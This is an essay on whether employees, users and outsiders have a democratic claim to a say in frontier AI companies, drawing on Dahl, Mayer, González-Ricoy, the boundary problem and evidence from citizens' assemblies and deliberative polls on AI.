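Dahl (2001), in *A Right to Workplace Democracy?*, replied that his case depended more on consequences than Mayer had understood. He thought he might have misled readers by writing in the book that his justification had "a more Kantian flavor", but he kept the argument and said that deleting the phrase would not change its structure. He also objected that most workers have neither capital nor scarce skills and so cannot bargain for a vote, which means that accepting a job is not valid consent to having no vote.

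Mayer (2001), in *A Rejoinder to Robert Dahl*, objected that Dahl had mistaken him for a libertarian who saw no coercion in the labour market. He had accepted that the choice could be hollow, and believed he had gone further on this point than Dahl. He suggested that advocates of workplace democracy would do better with an argument that did not depend on comparing firms with states.

Dahl and Mayer ended up agreeing that many workers have little real choice about whom they obey. They disagreed about the remedy. The welfare state Mayer favors helps people turn down bad jobs but doesn't protect them from the managers in the jobs they accept, which is presumably why he also wants workers to have a minimum of voice. Dahl claimed a right for all employees, but his point about bargaining power applies only to those who are badly placed to bargain, and some people at AI companies are very well placed.

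### Four people and an AI company

Narveson, Arneson and Mayer each ask a different question about a person who claims a vote. A "yes" in the table below weakens that person's claim.

| | Is the relationship voluntary? | Could they leave at a reasonable cost? | Could they have refused at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sought-after AI researcher | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| A contract worker who labels training data | Formally | Depends on what other work there is | Formally |
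| A user who can switch products | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who has never used AI | They have not entered one | No | No |

The researcher has the weakest claim of anyone who works for the company. She knew when she joined that she would not elect the directors, and her pay probably reflects that. Rival companies would hire her, though she might have to give up some unvested shares. Anderson's point about exchanging one authoritarian workplace for another applies to her, since the workforce elects no directors at any of the largest developers. Robert Nozick suggested that workers who want a democratic firm should found one. That is unrealistic for most people and slightly less so for her, but investors who paid for the computing would probably want control.

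González-Ricoy compares skilled employees who can easily quit to Gérard Depardieu, the French actor who left France after quickly obtaining Russian citizenship. Elections still matter to everyone else when a few citizens can easily emigrate, and he thinks the same is true of votes at work when a few skilled workers can easily leave their firms. This is a good reason to have rules that protect a whole workforce, but a weaker reason to think that an employee who can easily quit personally suffers an injustice without a vote.

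Dahl's reply fits the contract worker much better. Suppose she labels data for a contractor in a town with few other employers. Narveson would presumably still call the job voluntary. By Arneson's test she may have a claim, as workers in a one-company town do. Mayer would say her choice was hollow and she needs better alternatives and some minimum of voice. But although the contractor employs her, the AI developer may decide what she labels, how fast she works and how long the contract continues. A seat on the contractor's board would not let her change those decisions. And if she lives abroad, she is not one of the voters Mayer would entrust with reforming the developer.

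Users can generally leave more easily than workers or citizens. Econlib's *Exit and Voice* (2012), a blog post that favours exit over voice in economic life, argues that customers have a powerful exit option, workers have a harder but still workable one, and citizens have none, even in a democracy. Someone who can move to a rival model in a few minutes has a weak claim under any of the three tests.

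Some users are less free to quit. A business that has built its product on one company's model may find switching very expensive. Arneson would give this some weight, but Mayer would not, because the business agreed to the terms. An employee whose firm requires a particular model is somewhat like the worker in the closed shop, because the AI company's rules come with the job. But the employer chose the model and can drop it, so the employee's complaint is mainly against the employer.

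A person who has never used AI has not joined anything and so cannot quit. Researchers who quit and users who switch are partly in the same position, because leaving a company does not protect them from what it releases. Narveson's objection does not apply here, because it concerns people who came together by choice. He would probably look to property rights before votes, since on pollution *Democracy and Economic Rights* refers readers to Nozick and to Walter Block, who favours private-property solutions to environmental problems. Under that approach, a company that harmed a bystander might owe compensation, as a polluting factory might. Compensation could work for a moderate loss that the victim could trace to the company, but not for a disaster that killed the victims or cost more than the company could pay.

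Arneson's reasoning is more favourable to the outsider. He was writing about citizens, but he defended their vote as a way to make unavoidable consequences tolerable, and nobody can avoid the effects of a serious AI accident by choosing not to use the company's products.

Mayer's distinction weakens the researcher's claim but may strengthen the outsider's. He argues that conscripts deserve a vote because the people who claim power over them have no better right to it than they do. When a company releases a dangerous model, its managers also decide something important about strangers' lives without asking them, and they can't reply that the strangers accepted a salary for having no say. Mayer does not apply his argument to outsiders himself. He discusses residents, employees and club members, who all have to follow an organisation's rules. Extending his reasoning to people who follow none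 of a company's rules works only if bearing a company's risks counts as being subject to the company, which is itself disputed.

The inference also needs some limit. Drivers put strangers at risk without asking them, yet nobody thinks that pedestrians should vote on each driver's journeys. The two features that González-Ricoy uses to explain why towns need democracy might supply this limit, since a frontier model's risks could threaten people's basic interests and continue for as long as the model is in use. But pedestrians help elect the governments that make traffic law, and a critic could say that outsiders likewise need only a vote for the governments that regulate AI companies.

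Even if outsiders were the company's conscripts, it would not follow that its employees should run it. Mayer concludes that if capital conscripts workers as a class, they are entitled to an equal say over capital as a whole, but have no special right to govern the firm that employs them. By the same reasoning, the public would be entitled to control an AI company's releases, and the researcher would have the same vote on them as everyone else.

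## Whether people outside the company have a claim to a say

Dahl's proof supports giving votes to the people a firm governs. It starts from managers' authority over employees and assumes, among other things, that only people who are subject to a decision should make it. But the main reason for treating frontier AI companies differently from other firms is their effect on people they don't govern, such as users, workers in other industries and strangers who would suffer in a serious accident, and the proof doesn't cover those effects.

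González-Ricoy accepts that the largest companies can influence a society as much as a state does. In 1999, for example, General Motors had more revenue than the Netherlands. But he points out that if a company's effects on society justify giving people a say in its decisions, they justify giving one to every stakeholder, not only workers. By the same reasoning, foreigners should have a say in the decisions of any state that affects them. The argument therefore leads to stakeholder democracy and global democracy, which few supporters of workplace democracy set out to defend.

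Even if AI could harm everybody, it doesn't follow that AI workers should elect the board. Someone making this argument could add that workers would vote in everyone's interest, but that is a guess about behaviour and gives workers no right of their own to elect the board. Otherwise, they have to argue that outsiders themselves should have some control.

### Affected or subjected

Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who belongs to the group entitled to make a decision. A vote cannot settle it, because someone would first have to choose who may vote. States mostly avoid the question by relying on borders they inherited. Companies have also inherited an answer, which is that shareholders decide, but economic democrats reject it and so need another.

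Most of the debate is about two principles. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, while under the all-subjected principle, everyone whom it binds or coerces should. In *The Demos of the Democratic Firm*, González-Ricoy and Magaña use stricter versions. Each principle also excludes everyone who fails its test, and people count as affected only if a decision affects their interests substantially.

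They also distinguish two meanings of subjection. A rule subjects people *de jure* if it claims to bind them formally, whether or not anyone can enforce it. It subjects them *de facto* if someone can coerce them into following it, whether or not it formally binds them. Coercion here means, roughly, that someone credibly threatens to make you worse off unless you comply, and you comply at least partly because of the threat. Employees normally count as subjected in both senses. A neighbour who breathes a factory's fumes is subjected in neither sense, since the factory has not ordered her to do anything or threatened her.

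Dahl gave the all-affected principle its best-known modern wording. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, quote his view that "everyone who is affected by the decisions of a government" should be entitled to take part in it. He thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also described some troubling implications. School and zoning decisions affect different residents of the same city, so the electorate might have to change from one issue to the next. People who pay more tax might be entitled to more influence. A friend in Latin America had also told him, half seriously, that his people should be able to vote in American elections because the results affected them so profoundly, and Dahl wondered whether there was some wisdom in this.

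His later argument for a right to workplace democracy is framed in terms of subjection instead. It avoids the problem his friend raised only because it gives the friend no vote.

### Which effects count

The all-affected principle gives a say to a very large number of people. Whom a decision affects depends partly on what is decided, so nobody can list all the voters beforehand. Fung and Gray report that the philosopher Robert Goodin accepts this consequence and holds that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

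The principle would also give competitors a claim to vote. A company's prices substantially affect its rivals, so OpenAI and Anthropic would each have a claim to vote on the other's plans. Philipp Stehr, who defends the principle for firms, replies that the affected people could vote to keep competitors out. González-Ricoy and Magaña answer that if an electorate voted to disenfranchise women, the remaining electorate would not be democratic just because women had taken part in the vote. Likewise, if competitors belong in the electorate, their taking part in a vote to exclude them would not make the remaining electorate democratic.

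People affected by a decision also often seem to have no claim to a say in it. In Robert Nozick's example, a disappointed suitor may be deeply affected by someone's choice to marry another person but has no right to vote on it. Likewise, a business that hoped to trade with a cooperative has no right to a vote when the cooperative chooses another partner. González-Ricoy and Magaña therefore consider an amended principle, which includes only people whose interests a decision affects *objectionably*.

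This is much more plausible, though most of the difficulty now lies in deciding which effects are objectionable. González-Ricoy and Magaña deliberately take no position on that, and for AI companies a lot depends on it. A translator who loses clients to a cheaper model is in some ways like the disappointed trading partner, unlike a person whose savings a criminal steals with a model's help. If job losses from fair competition don't count, one of the largest groups that AI affects will need a different argument. The translator might complain that the whole economic system leaves her too exposed, but González-Ricoy and Magaña think such claims should go to the bodies that make the system's rules, chiefly states.

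Their other objection is that even the amended principle misses what is special about employees. They imagine a reckless waste incinerator whose fumes may stop both its workers and its neighbours from living healthy lives. But the company also tells the workers what to do, so for about half their waking hours it replaces their goals with its own, while it only limits how well the neighbours can pursue their goals. The neighbours' complaint may be as strong or stronger, but González-Ricoy and Magaña think it is of a different kind.

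They also think managers' authority over workers calls for a different remedy than fumes, which the law can simply ban. A firm exists because managers can move people to new tasks without negotiating a new contract each time. The law cannot remove that open-ended authority without removing the firm, so workers need a say in how managers use it.

The argument works well for an incinerator, because everyone knows the fumes are harmful and a regulator can set a limit. It may work less well for an AI company, because lawmakers cannot foresee every ability a new model will have, much as the people who write an employment contract cannot foresee every task. If a developer has similarly open-ended discretion over what it releases, part of the reason for giving employees a say would also apply to outsiders. Better regulation might narrow that discretion.

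Some people outside a company's formal workforce are already subject to it. González-Ricoy and Magaña discuss self-employed people who work for companies such as Uber under much the same conditions as employees. About a third of self-employed people in the European Union are in this kind of dependent position. A supplier with one dominant customer may also have to make whatever that customer demands, which subjects it to the customer in practice though not in law. A company can also coerce a town's residents into selling it their land by threatening to move its jobs elsewhere.

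Data labellers who depend on one AI developer resemble the Uber drivers, and a business that cannot operate without a particular model is somewhat like the supplier. Both may have good claims under the all-subjected principle. But they are a small part of the public, and the principle still excludes others who would be killed in an AI accident.

### A say in proportion to stake

One response to the boundary problem is to give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them, instead of treating inclusion as all or nothing. Fung and Gray consider this a more natural reading of the all-affected principle than equal votes, though harder to put into practice. Parent–teacher associations do something like this by admitting a school's parents and teachers but not everyone in the district. Dahl thought a similar tendency helped explain why the New York region had 1,467 separate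 political bodies.

Warren (2024) defends this idea more fully in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*. The interests that matter, in his view, are self-development, the chance to develop one's abilities, and self-determination, the chance to govern one's life alone and with others. The more a decision affects these interests, the stronger a person's claim to be included. Someone who would lose their home therefore has a much stronger claim than someone who would miss a new film because the cinema is full, which hardly affects these interests.

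Warren uses this to answer Nozick. The suitor has no claim to a vote on the marriage, because letting him impose that choice on someone else would violate the self-determination that democracy is supposed to protect. Warren also denies that the all-affected principle requires the whole world to vote on everything. Small stakes create only small claims, and people can have influence without voting, for example through public deliberation, legal standing or an organisation that represents them.

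Giving people influence in proportion to their stake still requires someone to measure the stakes. A company that did this itself would in effect be choosing its own electorate. The results would also depend on which of a model's effects were measured. If the issue were lost work, translators would have more say than farmers. If it were a disaster that could kill anyone, everybody's stake would be roughly equal, and the system would be close to one person, one vote, for the whole world. The company's employees would then have the same claim as anyone else, apart from their separate claim to a say over their working lives.

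### The argument that AI strengthens the case

People who think AI companies owe outsiders more than other firms do rarely set out the whole argument. A fairly strong version would be:

1. People have a claim to a say in a decision that seriously threatens their basic interests if they cannot avoid the threat and nothing else protects them adequately.
2. Frontier AI developers' decisions reach far more people than most companies' decisions do.
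3. Some of those decisions could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm that nobody could put right afterwards.
4. People outside the companies have no chance to refuse the risk.
5. Developers also build rules into their models that limit what other people can do.
6. Markets, courts and governments do not adequately protect outsiders from these decisions.
7. Therefore outsiders have a claim to a say in these decisions, and a stronger one than they have against ordinary companies.

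Premise 1 is a version of the amended all-affected principle. Anyone who accepts only the all-subjected principle will reject it, however dangerous AI turns out to be. Premise 6 could become false if governments regulated the developers well enough. The other four premises describe how AI companies supposedly differ from other firms, and some of these premises matter more than others.

Reach probably adds the least to a person's claim to a say. If an incinerator poisons ten people, each has as good a complaint as if it had poisoned ten million. Greater reach increases the total harm and the number of people with claims, but not the strength of each claim. It also makes it harder to give everyone a say, because ten million people can't all attend a meeting the way ten neighbours can.

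Premise 3 matters more. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), other people can keep copies indefinitely. Publishing weights therefore needs more justification than an ordinary release of the same model. A person who thinks the probability of catastrophe is negligible will give the premise little weight, but that is an empirical disagreement about AI, which a theory of democracy can't resolve.

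Even if the risk is substantial, it isn't obvious that people need a say in the company rather than just protection from harm. Most people who live near a nuclear power station presumably care more about its safety than about who elects the operator's directors. If everyone agreed on what counted as safe enough, a competent inspector might protect them as well as a vote would.

The case for a say is stronger where people disagree about which risks are worth taking. Fung and Gray take an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Even if his equipment worked perfectly and most Americans approved, people in the countries with worse storms could reasonably ask why he was entitled to make that choice for them.

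Releasing a powerful model may involve a similar choice, perhaps between faster medical research and a small chance of disaster. Technical tests can help estimate that chance, but they cannot determine how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal object to judging AI governance only by its outcomes, because this ignores who sets the goals. They think the people AI affects should decide those goals together.

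Premise 4, that outsiders have no chance to refuse, is largely true. A company can train a model on people's data without their knowledge, and nobody can opt out of a worldwide accident. The subjection option that Mayer describes protects job applicants, who can turn the job down, but not bystanders. The lack of a chance to refuse has little force on its own, because people also cannot refuse many ordinary effects of other people's choices, such as higher house prices when a neighbourhood becomes popular. But when the effect is a serious danger, the company is imposing that danger on people who never accepted it.

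Premise 5 doesn't bring outsiders under the all-subjected principle, because a model's refusal isn't subjection in either sense. Developers decide which requests a model will refuse, and if enough people rely on a few models for information and work, those decisions could restrict what a large part of society can easily do. But a refusal only prevents the user from doing something with that model. It doesn't order her to do anything or threaten her if she tries another tool.

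A developer's terms of use are closer to law because they formally bind users, and the company can enforce them by closing accounts. Losing an account is a minor sanction for someone with good alternatives, but for a business that depends on the model it may be severe enough to count as coercion. Premise 5 would be stronger still if a government required people to use a model, say to apply for benefits. The state would then do the coercing, but the developer would have written some of the rules that applicants had to follow. At present the premise supports a claim for some heavily dependent users, but it gives little support to a claim for people who never use AI.

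### Comparison with five other companies

Each of these features also appears in some older industry, as the table shows.

| | Whom it can harm outside its workforce | Could anyone undo the worst harm? | Can outsiders avoid the risk? | Does it make rules for outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Customers and close neighbours | Usually | Mostly | Hardly any |
| Drug company | Patients, and others if germs become resistant to its drugs | Not deaths or permanent injuries | Patients sometimes can | Hardly any |
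| Bank | Customers, and the wider economy in a crisis | Partly, at great public expense | Customers can change banks, but nobody can opt out of a crisis | Yes, for borrowers |
| Nuclear operator | People across a region, sometimes in several countries | No | Only by moving away | Hardly any |
| Social media platform | Users, people they write about, and voters | Partly | Users can leave, others cannot avoid the effects | Yes, for what users post |
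| Frontier AI developer | Potentially everyone | Not a catastrophe, and not the release of weights | No | Yes, for how people use its models |

The bakery is the only example that differs in kind from an AI developer in nearly every respect. Its customers can shop elsewhere, and food poisoning from its bread can harm or kill only the people who eat it. The parallel-case argument supports giving a vote in the bakery only to the bakers, if to anyone.

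AI companies differ from the other four companies mostly in degree. A bank can harm people who have never opened an account with it, so AI companies are not unusual in affecting people who never dealt with them. Social media platforms already decide what vast numbers of people may say in places that matter to them. A model can restrict a wider range of activities than a platform can, including private ones such as drafting a letter or writing software, but this seems to be the same kind of power.

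Nuclear operators are the closest comparison to frontier AI companies on risk. A nuclear accident can make land uninhabitable for decades and spread radiation to countries whose citizens had no say in building the reactor. AI would differ in kind only if an accident could permanently disempower or kill most of humanity, because then no unaffected society would remain to help the victims or learn from the mistake. A laboratory that engineered a sufficiently dangerous virus might create the same risk. A lesser AI disaster would belong on the same scale as a nuclear accident or a banking crisis.

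Another difference is legal rather than technological. Drug companies and nuclear operators normally need a regulator's permission before they sell a medicine or start a reactor, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. If this is the main reason outsiders are worse off with AI companies, a licensing law could remove much of the difference without giving them a vote in the company.

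The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than premise 7. Outsiders have the strongest claim to a say in the few decisions that could impose a catastrophic risk on them, such as releasing a dangerous model or publishing its weights. Their claim to a say in prices, product design or office locations is much weaker. They would have the same kind of claim against any other company that could do comparable damage.

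### Leaving outsiders to the democratic state

William Chan, who works on political theory and AI ethics at the University of Cambridge, thinks it is acceptable for companies to give outsiders much less power than employees. He argues for this in *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace* (dated 2026 in his Cambridge Advance Online profile, *Dr William Chan*). In his view, members of a democratic group all have the same rights and responsibilities, so a company doesn't make people members by inviting them to try a product before its launch. He therefore thinks that proposals to give outsiders only some input are uncontroversial and change little, while proposals to give them as much power as employees need a much stronger justification than their supporters have given.

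Chan considers four possible sources of that justification. He agrees that the company affects outsiders' interests. But they lack the shared culture and values that help colleagues understand one another, and the company does not have the authority over them that it has over its staff. He also doubts that equal power is necessary for the benefits people expect from wider participation. A company can learn from outsiders by consulting them, and members of the public can learn about AI without helping to run a laboratory.

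Chan is more worried about power inside the company. Employees who object to a harmful product depend for their jobs on the managers they are criticising, and executives who ignore their own ethics staff will probably ignore outsiders too. He therefore favours workplace democracy, in which employees would have power comparable to that of their leaders. He admits that employees might unanimously support a profitable but dangerous product, and that their votes would then make the decision look more legitimate. So he argues that democratic states should also have more control over technology companies, which would let the public constrain them through elected governments.

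This is a sensible division of labour for most of what a company does, but Chan's dilemma leaves out several possibilities between consultation and equal membership. Outsiders could have a minority of board seats, or a veto over a short list of dangerous decisions. Such a veto would give them more than an advisory role without making them members of the firm for other purposes. It also fits the view that people's influence should be proportional to their stake.

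Chan's appeal to shared culture is less convincing when a decision puts strangers at risk. Colleagues who trust one another and believe in the same project may deliberate well about their own work, but they may also all underestimate the same danger. Chan raises a similar problem about a unanimous workforce.

González-Ricoy and Magaña have a more practical reason for keeping most outsiders off the board. A board that represents more groups has more goals to balance and finds it harder to agree, and each group finds it harder to tell whether managers are serving it well. These problems are serious if outsiders share in governing the whole firm, as González-Ricoy and Magaña assume, but should be smaller if outsiders have power over only a few decisions. Even so, González-Ricoy and Magaña think the all-subjected principle works best when rules of justice, enforced mainly by the state, protect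 everyone else.

Warren objects that the all-subjected principle suits a world in which the main task was to make states democratic. Even most capable states now fail to control many of the forces that shape their citizens' lives. He also thinks the principle treats democracy too much as a defence against illegitimate coercion and neglects how it helps people act together. Anyone who relies on the state to protect outsiders has to show that the state can control the company and that it answers to those outsiders.

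In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for broad public participation in decisions about AI, partly because the people affected are a global public. In a sentence that Chan quotes, he writes that "the society that lives under AI is the global society". A board seat for the American public would leave out most of that society. Chan's reliance on the democratic state is equally open to this objection. If an American regulator approved a dangerous model, a Kenyan who might die in an accident would have no vote in the company or in the election that produced the regulator. Chan rightly says that who should be a citizen is a much wider question than AI governance, but that still leaves the Kenyan with no say.

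Companies do not gain a democratic mandate by promising to act for humanity. Erman and Furendal point out that nobody has authorised them to decide on other people's behalf. Being open about decisions and listening to critics may make later democratic control easier, but it does not give a company a mandate either. The same objection applies to trustees who choose their own successors, however public-spirited they are.

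States can delegate such a mandate to private bodies. Erman and Furendal cite the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a role under the Geneva Conventions in monitoring whether states follow the laws of war. States could in principle give an international body the power to stop the most dangerous AI releases. That body's authority would come indirectly from the citizens of the democracies that joined, so people in countries without free elections would still have little say.

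## The objection that AI decisions need experts

Someone who accepts that workers or outsiders have a claim to a say may still think it unwise to give them one, because they don't know enough. González-Ricoy quotes an executive who thought workplace democracy would "let the monkeys run the zoo". He calls the more polite version the epistemic argument:

1. People who lack the expertise to govern a complex institution sufficiently well should not govern it.
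2. Firms are complex institutions, and their workers lack that expertise.
3. Therefore workers should not govern firms.

The second premise has some support, since most employees have no training in investment policy, contracting or budgets. The first premise is harder to defend because it also applies to states. States are complex too, and many citizens lack the expertise to govern them, so by the same principle not all citizens should govern. The French politician Boissy d'Anglas used this argument in 1795 to defend restrictions on the vote, claiming that the best should govern and that the best were the more educated. Most people now reject that conclusion, so anyone who keeps the first premise for firms has to explain what makes firms different.

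González-Ricoy raises the possibility that efficiency, and therefore expertise, matters more in a firm than in a state. But citizens keep their votes even though states make decisions about wars and epidemics, where incompetence does far more harm than it does in most firms.

### Why AI looks like a harder case

A critic could accept all this for ordinary firms but make an exception for frontier AI. The decision to release a model depends on technical tests that few people can interpret. Much of the evidence is confidential, sometimes for good reason, since a detailed account of how a model helped testers design a weapon would help anyone trying to build one. And a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. In ordinary politics, voters can usually see the results of a mistake and vote differently next time, but people voting on a model's release could not examine the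 evidence beforehand and might have no chance to correct a mistake afterwards.

This argument is better than the one about monkeys because it doesn't assume that ordinary people are stupid. A brilliant physicist who had not seen the test results would be in the same position as everyone else.

Democratic states already face decisions of this sort, though. Plans for using nuclear weapons are technical and secret, and carrying them out is irreversible. Citizens don't vote on the plans, but few people conclude that generals should choose the president. The objection is therefore a good reason not to hold a referendum on each AI model, but a weaker reason to stop workers or the public from choosing some of the people who make decisions about the models.

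The objection also applies to the people who hold power now. Anthropic's trustees include the head of a global health charity and a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Both may be excellent trustees, but presumably neither could interpret the raw results of a safety test without help. OpenAI's chief executive also depends on his staff's risk assessments. If these people can decide well by relying on specialists, the critic needs to explain why elected directors could not do the same.

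### Deciding what to delegate

Dahl replied that people who cannot make a decision themselves may still be, in words that Mayer quotes, "qualified to set the terms on which they will delegate" it. At an AI company, the terms might cover which decisions go to specialists, how much risk the specialists may accept, what they must report and who can remove them. People can set sensible terms without knowing how a model works, much as a patient can ask for a second opinion without knowing how to perform surgery.

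Choosing experts takes judgement too. When two safety researchers disagree about how dangerous a model is, a layperson cannot repeat their tests. She can ask who pays each of them, whether they have been right before and whether other specialists agree, but these are imperfect guides. The people who know a model best also tend to work for the company that wants to sell it. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to handle AI guardrails, so people seem willing to delegate these decisions, though not to the companies.

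Democracies have long protected some expert decisions from voters, such as those made by central banks and constitutional courts. A critic might cite these examples to argue that the epistemic argument is more moderate than it looks, because it need not take away anyone's vote. González-Ricoy notes that people disagree about whether such protection is compatible with political equality or limits it for good reasons. In either case, a democratic firm could protect some tasks in the same way. He quotes the philosopher Jeffrey Moriarty, who thinks letting employees elect their chief financial officer would be as unwise as letting citizens elect the chairman of the Federal Reserve.

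Central bankers are independent, but elected politicians set the rules they work under. In the United States, the president nominates the Federal Reserve's governors, the Senate confirms them, and Congress can change the law that sets their goals. An AI company could have a similar arrangement. A board with elected members would set limits on risk and appoint a technical committee for fixed terms. If the committee stopped a release, the board could not overrule it, but could appoint different members when their terms ended. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already stop a release, but no elected body oversees it.

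The comparison with central banks has a weakness, because a safety committee would be harder to supervise. Inflation figures come out every month, so the public can tell fairly soon whether a central bank is missing its target. A safety committee that accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster would nearly always look just as successful as one that accepted none. Voters would have to judge it by its procedures, its published reasons and any near misses.

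### Brennan and the incompetent voter

The philosopher Jason Brennan, whose 2011 work González-Ricoy cites as a modern parallel to Boissy d'Anglas, argues that limiting the vote to people who show some basic competence may be less unjust than giving it to everyone. He compares an electorate to a jury. Jurors who convict a man without paying attention to the evidence, or because they dislike his religion, wrong him even if he is guilty, because they have used power over his life without the care it requires. Voters also impose their choices on people who cannot refuse them, so Brennan concludes that citizens have a right not to live under the decisions of an incompetent electorate.

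This argument rightly treats a vote as power over other people, not just as self-expression. If someone voted to release a dangerous model because she liked its jokes, the strangers she put at risk could justly complain.

People harmed by an AI model could complain if those who released it didn't understand it, but they would have a similar complaint against an executive who released it to raise the share price. A juror who stood to gain from a conviction would be as unfit as one who slept through the trial. Executives know far more about a model than the public does, but they also have much more to gain from a particular decision about it. Brennan also doesn't hold that knowledge alone gives anyone a right to rule. He argues that incompetence disqualifies people from power over others, which leaves open who among the competent should have it.

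Jurors are also laypeople. Courts let experts testify about DNA or fingerprints, but the jurors decide the verdict after hearing both sides. The comparison therefore supports informing the people who decide, and excluding those with a conflict of interest, at least as much as it supports handing the decision to specialists. Brennan could reply that jurors may spend days on one case, while most voters spend very little time on any issue. That is a fair point about mass elections, but it applies less to smaller bodies whose members have time to study.

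### Capability, likelihood and acceptable risk

Whether to release a model depends on what it can do, how likely it is to cause harm, and how much risk is acceptable in return for its benefits. Different people are expert on each of these questions.

Suppose tests show that a new model can guide an untrained person through most of the steps in making a dangerous virus. Public opinion has no bearing on whether this finding about the model's capability is true. The experts on this question are the engineers and evaluators who tested the model, many of whom work for the company, and virologists who can check whether the instructions would work.

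The likelihood of harm depends on the model, but also on how many people want to make such a virus, whether they could get the materials, and how quickly doctors would notice an outbreak. AI engineers have no special authority on most of this, and specialists in terrorism or public health have few past cases to learn from. Experts can rule out some estimates, but they might still honestly differ by a factor of a hundred.

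Now suppose the experts all agreed that the release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic that kills a million people, and that the model's contribution to medical research will save 200 lives. The expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100, so on average the release saves 100 more people than it kills. A person who cares only about the average would release the model. Someone else might refuse because a million deaths at once could damage a society in ways that scattered deaths do not, or because many of the people at risk will never receive the new medicines. Neither has made a technical mistake. Moral philosophers can point out where someone's principles conflict, but their training gives them no authority to choose for everybody.

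At present, the companies largely decide how much risk is acceptable. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) points out that the outside evaluators they bring in judge models against risk thresholds that the companies themselves define. Even a perfect measurement of a model's risk would not show whether the threshold was right.

DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* proposes a simple division of labour, in which experts explain what is possible and public deliberation establishes what is desirable. Rose similarly wants the public to define values and priorities and experts to handle the technical implementation. This is sensible, but it leaves out how likely the possible outcomes are, which is what much of the disagreement about AI is about. Values also affect the technical work, because someone has to decide which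 dangers to test for and whether a false alarm is worse than a missed danger. And to decide how much risk is acceptable, people need facts, such as whether waiting six months would reduce it.

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually selected by lot, who study an issue and make recommendations. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to setting values and acceptable levels of risk, and to reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately. It argues that they are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share. For emergencies, the essay proposes that an assembly set limits in advance and that officials act quickly within them.

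That last proposal answers part of the objection from secrecy. Before anyone runs a confidential test, people can decide how much risk they will accept, and specialists can then apply that limit to the results. The proposal works less well when a model turns out to have an ability that nobody considered when setting the limit.

### What happens when ordinary people deliberate about AI

The division of labour assumes that laypeople can make sensible judgements once they have the relevant facts. Some of the evidence for this comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes how organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. A second survey measures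 how their views have changed. Participants often know more by the end.

Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, ran such a poll in Norway in 2022. They asked participants whether the government should use AI to help decide where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole. The study's supplement compares 118 people who deliberated with a control group of 89. On a seven-point scale, support for the three uses rose 0.85 to 1 point more among the deliberators than in the control group, whose views barely changed. The deliberators also felt they knew more about AI, though this was a self-rating, not a test.

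After deliberating, participants rated parole at about 4.5 and the other two uses at about 5.2. But a similar gap existed beforehand, so their greater caution about parole did not come from deliberating. The participants were also more educated than the people they were drawn from. The researchers drew 24,001 people at random and recruited 207, of whom 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of those drawn. Weighting the results by age, gender and county made almost no difference, but the weights did not correct for education.

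Participants in vTaiwan, a public consultation process in Taiwan, discussed the five statements about AI that had most divided people online. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 53.1% changed their position on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and 30.0% changed theirs on whether the market should settle AI's effects on industry. This suggests that many participants were willing to reconsider their views. It doesn't show that their new views were better, and neither does the rise in support in Norway.

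A citizens' assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, shows more about how people reason. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes how 29 residents, selected at random and then balanced to match the county's population, met over three weekends in spring 2026 to advise the county government on its use of AI. They worked for about 40 hours, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*. Each recommendation needed 80% support in an anonymous vote, and 35 passed. A proposal to use AI to help employees and not to replace whole departments failed with 79%.

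One group proposed that the county stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others preferred a 5% limit. An auditor can measure the error rate, but the residents were debating how much error the public should accept. The residents also recommended an oversight board of independent technical experts, community members and county employees, which one participant said would classify each system by risk and plan the audits. This is close to what Dahl had in mind, because the residents left the technical work to others but wanted a say in the terms.

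The assembly had no control group, and 29 people are too few to reliably estimate the county's opinion. The organisers also strongly influenced what the residents discussed. Some participants complained that facilitators kept steering them away from the environmental effects of data centres, and wrote a separate appendix in their own time. No county employees spoke to the assembly, though several members wanted to question the people whose work they were making rules for.

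Larger exercises have used the same general method. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 exercise in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions in areas such as work, healthcare and housing, with control groups of 273 and 67. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum held a month later, with support from AI companies, in which 503 people in the United States and India gave their views on AI agents.

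All these groups considered how organisations should use AI or what rules should apply to it, but none had to make the decisions involved in running a company. They did not have to choose a chief executive, approve a budget, or decide on a release using confidential test results while a rival prepared to launch first. The Snohomish residents could only advise. None of the exercises gave experts the same decision for comparison, so they cannot show whether laypeople decide better or worse than the people now in charge.

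Another difficulty is that deliberation takes time. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore would prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading to a global citizens' assembly, but she concedes there may not be time. She suggests starting with a quick online consultation through the companies' chatbots. That would reach far more people, but it would lack much of the study and discussion that make the other exercises informative.

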